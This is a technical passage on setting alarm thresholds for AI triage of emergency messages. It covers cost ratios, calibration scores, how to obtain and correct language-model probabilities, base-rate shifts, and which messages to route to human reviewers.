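A poor threshold accounts for much, but not all, of ChatGPT Health's poor result. At the same false-alarm rate of about 10%, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. Changing ChatGPT Health's threshold could not close that gap, because it would only move the tool along its own curve, and the tool was below GPT-5-mini's curve. GPT-5-mini's improvement at ratios of 5 and 10 fits this account, because lowering a threshold usually adds false alarms and this instruction added none.

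Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied one consistent cost ratio. The answer format could also have contributed, since ChatGPT Health chose among four letters while the models in this experiment answered yes or no. OpenAI has not published the tool's instructions, and the version originally tested is no longer available, so nobody outside the company can tell these causes apart.

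The ratios inferred from the models' stated probabilities suggest that all the models leaned moderately or strongly towards safety by default, yet ChatGPT Health's decisions look like those of a system that prioritises avoiding unnecessary visits. The product may have behaved differently from the bare model. The difference may also reflect the poor calibration of most of the models' probabilities, since a model that understates risk can appear cautious by its own probabilities while missing many emergencies.

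### Fitting the threshold to local cases

Poor calibration can make the break-even rule lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that about 5% of the messages a model rates at 2% are really emergencies. With a cost ratio of 20, these messages should raise an alarm, but a service that applied the rule to the model's 2% rating would not flag them.

Yamin and colleagues propose fitting the threshold to cases that local clinicians have reviewed. The service collects the model's probability for each case. For each possible threshold, it then adds up 20 points for every missed emergency and 1 for every false alarm. It keeps the threshold with the lowest total, which in this example might be 2% or less. The threshold can then be stored in ordinary software outside the model, where rewording the decision prompt cannot change it. The probabilities remain wrong, but this matters less if the model still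 generally gives emergencies higher probabilities than other messages.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) gives another reason to keep the decision outside the model. Jev had the most accurate probabilities of five models on two sets of test cases, but came fourth at choosing the right action on one of those sets.

Yamin and colleagues say a "modest sample" of reviewed cases would be enough to set the threshold, but that depends on the base rate. If 2% of messages are emergencies, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20. One unusual emergency with a very low score could lower the threshold enough to add many false alarms, and a sample without such a case could leave the threshold too high. The service would also have to refit the threshold if the messages or the model changed.

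### Can lives and inconvenience share a scale?

Setting the threshold from the costs of error assumes that someone can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency, but some people will not set a limit. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and health professionals to choose between two scans for bowel cancer. One found more cancers but also sent more healthy people for a colonoscopy. The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer found, the highest number offered. Of the 72 patients in the analysis, 27 (38%) would not give up the more sensitive scan at any number.

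A patient may understandably refuse to trade, but a service that did so would have to flag every message. False alarms can also injure people. Boone and colleagues told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 in 500 cases, so 4,250 unnecessary ones would cause eight or nine perforations. After the researchers stressed such harms, about a third of the participants who had at first refused to trade changed their minds. In emergency work, a false alarm can occupy the crew or reviewer that another patient needs, so false alarms as well as missed emergencies can lead to deaths.

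Health economists use a common scale, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is equal to one year in full health. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) modelled nine tools that decide whether an ambulance in England should take a patient to a major trauma centre. England's health service usually pays up to £20,000 for each QALY gained, and sometimes up to £30,000. The best tool had a sensitivity of only 28% at £20,000 per QALY, compared with 88% at £30,000. A modest disagreement about the value of a QALY could therefore decide whether the chosen tool missed 72% of severe injuries or 12%. The result also changed if the model assumed that patients with moderate injuries benefited from trauma centres, which nobody had established. A common scale makes the trade-off explicit, but a service should test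 how much its answer depends on the numbers it chose.

### A cap on the miss rate

A service can avoid naming a ratio by setting a limit on missed emergencies and choosing the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms within that limit. Trauma care already works this way. The American College of Surgeons has the targets mentioned earlier, and *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports a Dutch limit of 10% on missed severe injuries.

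Caps are easier to explain to the public and to check against records, but a cap still implies a ratio. In the example of 10,000 messages, a cap of 5% allows setting A. Tightening it to 1% requires setting B, which means the service accepts about 184 false alarms for each extra emergency it catches.

A cap may also be impractical to meet. According to the Taipei study, no trauma system covering all hospitals meets these limits while keeping over-triage acceptable, and Pollard and colleagues concluded that a sensitivity of 95% would not be cost-effective in England. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) found the same conflict when they asked 313 Dutch family doctors about sudden heart problems such as heart attacks. For patients without typical symptoms, most would accept a missed-diagnosis rate of only 0.1–1.0%, but most also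 wanted no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each real case. Using clinical judgement alone, doctors could get the missed-diagnosis rate below 1% only by referring almost everyone. It may be possible to meet both limits with a better classifier, but not just by changing the threshold.

### Who sets the ratio

The people who choose the ratio rarely suffer from the errors. In the bowel cancer study, the median professional accepted 1,250 false positives for each extra cancer detected, while the patients' figure was 4,250. A gap of this size can change which setting is best. Of the four settings in the table above, a ratio of 1,250 favours B, while a ratio of 4,250 favours flagging every message and doing without the classifier. These figures are only an illustration, because bowel screening is a poor guide to emergency messages.

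Patients' answers alone should not settle the matter, since they were imagining their own scan and had no reason to think about a queue. Managers, however, see the problems that false alarms cause every day and may never hear about a missed emergency. Harskamp and colleagues argue that science cannot determine the right ratio and that people outside medicine have to be included in the discussion. Callers can't take part during an emergency, so the discussion has to happen beforehand. Otherwise, the service will use whatever ratio the model happens to apply.

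Publishing the ratio would at least let people challenge it. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* (2026) describes a proposal to label medical AI systems by how they behave in test cases that involve value judgements. A label could show that a model usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients.

A single ratio can also hide that errors affect some groups more than others. According to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, hospitals in Norway failed to send a trauma team to 29.7% of severely injured women and 21.7% of severely injured men in 2023. The hospitals would have met an overall cap of 25%, even though the rate for women was well above it. Separate caps for each group would reveal such a gap, although small groups have too few emergencies to measure their rates precisely.

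### When crews run out

Since a false alarm does more harm when staff are busy, the best threshold changes with the workload. If a false alarm does twice as much harm during a busy hour, the ratio of harm from a missed emergency to harm from a false alarm falls from 20 to 10, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. A message with a 7% probability would trigger an alarm on a quiet morning but not during a storm. Changing the threshold this way may save more lives overall, but would be hard to explain to the family of someone whose message got no alarm. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of systems that warn of life-threatening infections, recommends considering beds and staff when choosing thresholds.

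The basic net benefit formula assumes that someone acts on every alert. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show how to calculate the net benefit a service can achieve with limited resources. Suppose one reviewer can read 1,440 alerts a day. Setting A raises 1,170, so the reviewer can read them all, including the 190 emergencies. Setting B raises 2,648, including 198 emergencies. If the reviewer reads a random 1,440 of them, they will find only about 108 emergencies, and the more sensitive setting will have helped fewer people. If they start with the highest scores, they will find at least the 190 found under A, and the threshold hardly matters because the reviewer's time limits how many alerts are read.

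A service can fix its alert workload or its miss rate, but the other will then vary from place to place. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. When the model could flag only 10% of patients, it identified 52% of deaths in one hospital dataset and 34% in another. To identify 90% of deaths, it had to flag 37% of patients in the first dataset and 75% in the second.

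### More than two levels of urgency

Missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than missing a broken wrist, and many messages need a response somewhere between an ambulance and a routine appointment. The break-even rule extends to these cases if the service sets a cost for each combination of response and real need. These invented costs are in units of one unnecessary ambulance:

| Response | Life-threatening | Needs care today | Routine |
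|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance now | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Appointment today | 15 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Routine appointment | 20 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose a message has a 4% chance of being life-threatening, a 30% chance of needing care today and a 66% chance of being routine. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding across the row gives an expected cost of 0.90 for the ambulance, 0.73 for the appointment today and 1.70 for the routine appointment, so the best response is to see the patient today. With only two labels and a cost ratio of 20, the system would not have raised an alarm, because 4% is below the 4.8% threshold.

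*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* extends net benefit in a similar way. Using three levels is harder because it requires six costs instead of two, people can disagree about each cost, and the model has to supply a good probability for every level. A service could first check whether changing the costs it is least sure of alters the response. In this example, the appointment today remains the best choice until the cost of giving one to a patient with a life-threatening condition rises from 15 to more than about 19.

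## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted, and how to correct it

The break-even rule compares a threshold with the probability that a message is an emergency, so it works only as well as that probability. Many tools instead report their confidence in the label they chose. If a tool reports 90% confidence in "not urgent", that implies a 10% chance of an emergency, about twice the 4.8% needed for an alarm at a cost ratio of 20. A service can do this subtraction itself when there are only two labels, but with four, the remaining 10% could belong to any of the other three, so the service needs a probability for every label.

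A model can also report high confidence when it is wrong. In the psychiatric test described earlier, the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers on all 23 emergencies they missed.

### Where the number comes from

The easiest method is to ask the model for a probability, which works even with models that a company offers only as a chat service. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models this way. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

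Researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years. Changing that margin changed only the difficulty of the question. With a margin of one year, the models were overconfident, stating 34.2% on average when the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the real probability was 92.0%. A message that leaves out a crucial symptom is also hard to classify, so stated confidence may well be least reliable on the messages where a service needs it most.

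Models also round their probabilities. On the age task, 91.4% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. A model that gives only multiples of 5% can't rate a message between 0% and 5%, so cost ratios of 20 and 99, which give thresholds of 4.8% and 1%, would produce the same alarms.

A model's stated confidence may partly measure whether it will stick to its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model was later shown its own answer and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". In almost every test, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. High confidence in the label "routine" may therefore mean that the model will stick to that label,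 which is much less useful than knowing whether the label is correct.

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. A service can use these probabilities to estimate the model's confidence without asking the model to state it. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", for example, the service can read off the probability of "yes". Kumaran found that these probabilities, after a simple correction, separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a labelled scale.

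But some companies don't reveal token probabilities, and when a model reasons in writing before it answers, these probabilities don't reliably show its confidence. Once the model has written "so the answer is yes", the next "yes" is nearly certain, even if the earlier reasoning expressed doubt. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by cutting the reasoning off at 90% of its length and measuring the answer's probability at that point.

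Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in three models, which seems to contradict Kumaran. However, the models had already written out their reasoning, which would have pushed the token probabilities up. The studies also used different measures. Kumaran measured how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, while Michael's team measured whether the scores match how often the models are right. A service can correct scores that are consistently too high, but improving a poor ranking takes a better model or more information.

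A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model answers "emergency". It also works with any model, but 20 runs cost 20 times as much as one, and it measures small probabilities poorly. If a model answers "emergency" 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't do so in any of 20 runs. A model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 25 one-letter answers to the asthma case were all wrong, so this method would have put the probability of an emergency at zero.

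Some models produce probabilities as their normal output. Small classifiers do this, but they need labelled messages for training. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each option a developer defines, but using it makes the service dependent on one company. Neither is guaranteed to be well calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that neural networks had become less well calibrated as they became more accurate. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still improve its score by raising its confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same warning about newer text classifiers.

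### Two ways to score probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and what happened. If $p_i$ is the probability for message $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups messages with similar probabilities. It takes the gap between the average probability and the observed share of emergencies in each group, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Lower is better for both scores. Here they are for ten invented messages, three of them emergencies:

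| Probability given | Messages | Emergencies | Observed share | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.23 | 0.83 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.23, or 0.12. The Brier score is 1.38 divided by 10, or 0.138.

Suppose a program gives all ten messages a 30% probability of being emergencies, regardless of their content. Three of the ten are emergencies, so its ECE is 0, the best possible score. Its Brier score is 0.21, worse than the model's, because it doesn't separate emergencies from other messages. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares such a program to a weather forecast that gives the same long-run average every day, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone make decisions.

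When emergencies are rare, ECE can also be low even if poor calibration causes some to be missed. In the earlier example, 5% of the messages that a model rated at 2% were emergencies. If 300 of 10,000 daily messages were rated this way, the error would add only 0.0009 to the ECE, but at a cost ratio of 20 it would cause 15 missed emergencies a day.

Flores and colleagues point out that, for a single threshold, calibration matters only in that the model's estimate and the true risk should fall on the same side of the threshold. A service with a 4.8% threshold can tolerate a model that estimates 95% when the true risk is 70%, but it should look closely at messages rated between about 1% and 10%.

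### Five models on staged patient messages

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* shows how far these scores can diverge. It used CARE-Bench, a set of cases in which a patient reveals information in up to three stages. At each stage, or decision point, the model has to choose whether to ask for missing information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. The main test had 135 decision points from 62 cases.

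Jev output its own probabilities for the four actions, and four general models were prompted for theirs. Reasoning was turned off or kept to a minimum, and the action with the highest probability counted as the model's choice. The last row of the table is a baseline that gave every patient the same four probabilities, based on how common each action was in a separate set of cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Missing information recognised (of 37) | Urgent cases found (of 26) |
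|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57.0% | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6% | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 | 25 |
| Jev | 53.3% | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 | 24 |
| Baseline | 35.6% | 0.730 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline had by far the best ECE, so anyone choosing a model by ECE alone would have picked it, even though it found no urgent cases. It always assigned a probability of 36.5% to a non-urgent appointment, which was the correct action at 35.6% of decision points, a gap of 0.009.

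These Brier scores add up the squared differences for all four actions, so they are higher than in the ten-message example. Assigning each action a 25% probability would score 0.75. Jev had the best Brier score but ranked fourth for accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate and found every urgent case. Jev's Brier score was only about 0.02 better than those of DeepSeek Flash and Sol, and with 62 cases, chance could explain that difference. On another score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, Jev did slightly worse than the baseline.

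The reference labels are also open to question. According to Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and labels from real medical conversations. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases that GPT-5.5 flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement.

### Recognising that a message lacks information

The models did worst at the 37 decision points where the right action was to ask a question. Each model recognised between 0 and 10 of these and otherwise recommended some form of care. Letting models answer in their own words helped only a little. When Hua and colleagues did this with 11 models, after a short safety instruction, the models asked for the missing information in 33.5% of the cases that needed it.

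The researchers then asked Jev a separate yes/no question, whether there was enough information to recommend care. It correctly flagged 36 of the 37 cases that lacked enough information, but it also flagged 54 of the 98 that had enough. A clinic using this question would follow up two-thirds of all messages, and 60% of those follow-ups would be unnecessary. Jev's probabilities were also less accurate than those of a program that gave every message the same probability, with a Brier score of 0.212 compared with 0.199 (lower is better).

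Choosing a better threshold helped. The study set one on separate cases, allowing false positives in at most 10% of those with enough information. On the test cases, Jev recognised 26 of the 37 that lacked information, with false positives in 15 of the 98 that had enough (15%). This exceeded the 10% limit, but the result was much more usable than either extreme. With a threshold chosen the same way, Jev's original four-action probabilities could be used to identify 17 of the 37, up from 3, because Jev had often given "ask for information" a raised probability without ranking it first.

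The wording of the question also affected Jev's answers. In a follow-up, rewording the first sentence changed 15 of 135 answers, while repeating the identical question changed only one. A service that edits its prompt should therefore test the model's probabilities again.

### The same models on emergency referrals

The models did much better on 453 conversations from HealthBench, where they had to decide whether the user needed emergency care now, needed it only if some unstated fact was true, or did not need it. They caught 131 to 137 of the 139 clear emergencies and sent at most 6 of the 134 people without an emergency straight to emergency care.

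Jev again had the best Brier score (0.299), just ahead of Sol (0.306). This time Jev correctly put 154 of the 180 cases that depended on an unstated fact in the middle category. It also put 61 of the 134 non-emergencies there, which could mean many extra questions for patients.

The HealthBench task was probably easier than CARE-Bench. It left out 29 conversations in which no category had the support of most physicians, and its middle category allows conditional advice such as "go now if you also have chest pain", whereas CARE-Bench requires the model to hold back and ask. Expected calibration error (ECE) for the same models was lower on HealthBench than on CARE-Bench, at 0.081 versus 0.226 for Jev and 0.069 versus 0.241 for Sol. A vendor's calibration figure from one set of messages is therefore weak evidence of calibration on another.

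### Do reasoning models state better probabilities?

Reasoning models appeared much better calibrated than chat models in the test by Michael and colleagues. On the age task, their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models. Their stated probabilities also correlated more strongly with the real ones (0.94 compared with 0.48). But the chat group included small and old models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3, and every model was prompted to reason step by step, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

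Comparisons between closely matched models are less encouraging. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-80B on marking students' answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence before and after it solved logic problems. Their ECE results were:

| Model and task | Without or before reasoning | With or after reasoning |
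|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, marking chemistry explanations | 0.197 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-80B, marking short answers (SciEntsBank) | 0.126 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-80B, marking short answers (Beetle) | 0.132 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic problems | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Claude's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well after it had solved the problems, so the reasoning seems to have added false certainty. But the reasoning level changed the ECE of GPT-OSS-120B by at most 0.009 on the marking tasks, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning and ordinary models on short factual questions. An earlier study cited in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) did find that longer reasoning made models more overconfident.

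The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. In tests of models that read images as well as text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated, but made agreement across repeated answers better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. Confidence can also be estimated from a model's internal state just before it answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a simple formula applied to that state was much better calibrated on factual questions than the number the model wrote. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't give.

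None of these studies used emergency messages. The experiment on ChatGPT Health's vignettes ran its models at three reasoning levels, and most of their probabilities were still poorly calibrated. A service has no good reason to assume that an event a reasoning model rates at 5% will happen about 5% of the time.

### Calibration on disaster posts

One simple way to improve a model's stated confidence is to have it quote its evidence. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) asked four models to categorise 3,000 tweets from ten disasters and state their confidence. In some versions, the models also had to quote the words in the tweet that supported the category. GPT-4o mini's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.063 to 0.036 when it quoted the words before choosing a category, and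 to 0.050 when it quoted them afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.075 to 0.065 and 0.056 respectively, and accuracy hardly changed.

The team then tested whether the content of the quotes mattered. In a version that asked for confidence in a separate prompt, GPT-4o mini had an ECE of 0.035 when evidence was quoted first. Replacing the evidence with unrelated phrases raised the ECE to 0.074, slightly worse than with no evidence. So the benefit came from the relevance of the evidence, and a longer prompt alone would not have helped.

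This test was easier than a live feed, though. The team used only five categories and dropped "not humanitarian" and "other relevant information", partly because models tended to quote the whole tweet for these, but a rescue service has to sort through many such posts. The method may also work badly when recognising an emergency depends on what the sender leaves out, since the model can't quote a missing fact.

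Other researchers have tried to calibrate small classifiers during training. Few posts are labelled at the start of a disaster, so a common method called self-training has a classifier label the rest and learn from its own labels. This can reinforce its mistakes and make it overconfident. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared self-training with several alternatives on ten disasters, reporting F1 scores that give every category equal weight. In LG-CoTrain, GPT-4o labels the posts, and two small classifiers learn from those labels and from each other. AUM-ST-MixUp blends posts that are hard to classify with easier ones, which discourages extreme probabilities.

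| Method | F1, 5 labelled posts per category | ECE | F1, 50 labelled posts per category | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 0.448 | 0.305 | 0.655 | 0.165 |
| LG-CoTrain | 0.608 | 0.174 | 0.645 | 0.108 |
| AUM-ST-MixUp | 0.476 | 0.190 | 0.639 | 0.064 |

With 50 labelled posts per category, AUM-ST-MixUp has a very slightly lower F1 but a much lower ECE. The size of the ECE advantage is uncertain. *Calibrated Semi-Supervised Models for Disaster Response based on Training Dynamics*, by Gupta, Gautam and colleagues, introduced the method and tested it on the same ten disasters. It reported an ECE of 0.163 with 50 labelled posts, about two and a half times as high as in the comparison above. Differences in tuning may explain the gap.

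An average ECE also barely reflects how well a classifier is calibrated on requests for help. Only 38 of the 4,384 training posts from Hurricane Florence were requests or urgent needs, so a classifier could be badly wrong about all 38 and still have an excellent ECE.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A service can also leave the model alone and correct its probabilities with a formula fitted to labelled messages. The common formulas work on the log odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Temperature scaling divides $z$ by a single number $T$. Platt scaling multiplies $z$ by one number and adds another. In both cases the function $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability:

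$$q_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right) \qquad q_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b) \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The table shows the effects of temperature scaling with $T = 2$ and Platt scaling with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1.5$, all of which are invented values.

| Original probability | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 25% | 6.9% |
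| 50% | 50% | 18.2% |
| 90% | 75% | 40.1% |

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on tests with images and documents. But a temperature above 1 makes a model less confident by moving every probability towards 50%, even though most messages to an emergency service are harmless. A temperature of 2 raises a probability of 2% to 12.5%, well above the 4.8% threshold, which could cause thousands of extra alarms. Platt scaling suits rare events better because it can also shift all the probabilities down.

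Isotonic regression corrects a model's probabilities without assuming a formula. It fits a series of steps that never go down as the original probability rises. If 5% of the messages that the model rates at 2% are emergencies, the regression can learn to replace 2% with 5%. It needs more data than methods that assume a formula, because a few unusual emergencies can move a whole step.

All three methods need labelled messages that the service did not use to train the model, and those messages should resemble the ones it will receive. Many such messages can be needed. Suppose a service labels 300 messages that the model rated 2% and finds that 15 of them, or 5%, are emergencies. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be above or below the 4.8% threshold. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 1,800 labelled messages in that range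 alone. An urgency scale with more levels makes this harder. With four levels, the most general version of Platt scaling has 20 numbers to fit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that it usually fits quirks of the sample unless the sample is large.

None of these corrections can move an emergency above a message that the model rated as riskier. For a single alarm threshold, they have much the same effect as the fitted thresholds described earlier, which are a partial remedy for the same reason. Corrected probabilities do let the service change its cost ratio without refitting. But some outputs contain too little information to correct. Kumaran found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of exactly 100 more than 98% of the time, so any formula would give nearly all of its answers the same corrected confidence.

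### When the base rate changes

Reading thousands of harmless messages to find a few emergencies is expensive, so services often label a sample that contains more emergencies than usual. In Noora's test set, for example, 34% of the messages were emergencies. Probabilities calibrated on such a sample will be far too high on a line where only 2% of messages are emergencies.

The correction uses odds. If $b_0$ is the base rate where the model was calibrated and $b_1$ is the new one:

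$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{b_1/(1-b_1)}{b_0/(1-b_0)}$$

A model calibrated where 34% of messages are emergencies is now used where only 2% are, and it gives one message a 30% probability of being an emergency. The odds for that message are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. The base-rate odds are 0.34/0.66 = 0.515 in the old setting and 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 in the new one. The corrected odds are 0.429 × 0.0204/0.515 = 0.017, or a probability of about 1.7%. With a cost ratio of 20, the uncorrected 30% triggers an alarm and the corrected 1.7% does not. On the model's original scale, the alarm threshold should now be about 56%.

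Failing to correct for a change in the base rate is more dangerous when emergencies become more common than when they become rarer. Suppose a model calibrated on a clinic inbox where 2% of messages are emergencies moves to a line where 20% are. A message it rates at 4% would have about a 34% probability of being an emergency, but the service would not raise an alarm.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) stresses that the formula is valid only if the original probabilities were well calibrated. A language model that states "30%" may never have been calibrated on any group of messages, and then there is no old base rate to put into the formula.

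The formula also assumes that only the proportion of emergencies has changed, and that emergencies and harmless messages each look the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this kind of change from others that the formula can't correct. A flood brings messages from people on roofs, which a model calibrated in dry weather may not recognise. A clinic might start treating a symptom as an emergency when it used to treat it as routine. Or the labelled sample might contain unusually difficult messages, so that its harmless messages look more alarming than those on the live line. In all these cases, the service needs to label new messages and recalibrate.

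If only the base rate has changed, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold should stay the same. Noora's false-alarm rate was lower in live use than in the test, so more than the base rate must have changed.

A service that doesn't know its new base rate can label a random sample of live messages or estimate the rate without labels. To estimate it without labels, the service corrects all the probabilities using a first guess at the base rate, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. Alexandari and colleagues found this method hard to beat when the probabilities were well calibrated first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also notes that overconfident classifiers need calibrating before such an estimate. The formula's main assumption is least likely to hold during a storm, because a storm changes what people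 write about as well as the base rate. Yet a service may especially want to use the method then, because the base rate may change within hours and nobody has time to label messages.

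## Choosing which messages a person checks

At a cost ratio of 20, a message with a 3% probability of being an emergency sets off no alarm. A service with staff to spare can instead have a person read the message before deciding whether to raise one.

### Clear, alert or review

The break-even rule can include this option if the service puts a cost on the reviewer's time. Let a missed emergency cost 20, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.2, and suppose for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. For a message with probability $p$ of being an emergency, the expected costs are:

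$$\text{clear} = 20p \qquad \text{alert} = 1-p \qquad \text{review} = 0.2$$

Review has a lower expected loss than clearing the message when $20p > 0.2$, or $p > 0.01$. It has a lower expected loss than raising an alert when $1-p > 0.2$, or $p < 0.80$. The system should therefore clear messages with $p$ below 0.01, raise an alert for those with $p$ above 0.80, and pass the rest to a person.

Now suppose the reviewer catches 90% of emergencies and correctly clears 95% of non-emergencies. The cost of review then includes the reviewer's own misses and false alarms:

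$$\text{review} = 0.2 + 0.10 \times 20p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 1.95p$$

Having a person check a message has a lower expected loss than clearing it when $20p > 0.25 + 1.95p$, or $p > 0.25/18.05 \approx 0.014$. It has a lower expected loss than sending an alert when $1-p > 0.25 + 1.95p$, or $p < 0.75/2.95 \approx 0.25$.

| Probability of an emergency | Clear | Alert | Perfect review | Imperfect review |
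|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.01 |

The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit falls from 80% to 25%, because an imperfect reviewer will sometimes stop help from reaching a person who needs it. The 90% and 95% figures are invented, so a service would have to measure its own reviewers' accuracy.

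A message with a 3% probability of being an emergency should go to a reviewer, even though the model is 97% confident that it is not one. With two labels, the model is least certain at 50%, where raising an alert without waiting for a reviewer has the lowest expected loss. A service that gives reviewers the lowest-confidence labels may therefore spend much of their time on messages that should already have triggered an alert.

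### Checking the labels the model is least sure of

Selecting by confidence is simple, though, and it does find errors. dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, asked four models to classify disaster tweets and to give the probability that each label was correct. A disaster manager would then check the 20% of tweets with the lowest probabilities. The study measured the result with "effective accuracy", the accuracy of the model and the person together:

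$$\text{effective accuracy} = \frac{n-c}{n}\,A_{\text{model}} + \frac{c}{n}\,A_{\text{human}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tweets and $c$ is the number that the person checks. $A_{\text{model}}$ is the model's accuracy on the unchecked tweets, and $A_{\text{human}}$ is the person's accuracy on the checked ones, which the study assumed to be 100%.

One task was to decide whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid. The table gives averages over six disasters, calculated from the published results. The last column shows what a perfect choice of tweets would have achieved.

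| Model | No checks | Random 20% | Least confident 20% | Best possible 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 86.3% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 79.2% | 86.8% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 78.2% | 79.8% | 93.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.8% | 75.2% | 77.0% | 88.5% |

Having a person check the tweets with the lowest model confidence beat checking random tweets by about 8 points for GPT-4o and 4 for GPT-4o mini, but by less than 2 for the two smaller models. About half of GPT-4o's mistakes were in the 20% of tweets where its confidence was lowest, so a person who checked only those would miss the other half.

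These estimates are probably too high, as dela Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, because real reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, effective accuracy would fall by two percentage points. They might do worse on the selected tweets, because many of the ones the team examined by hand fitted more than one category. All four models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at detecting their own errors.

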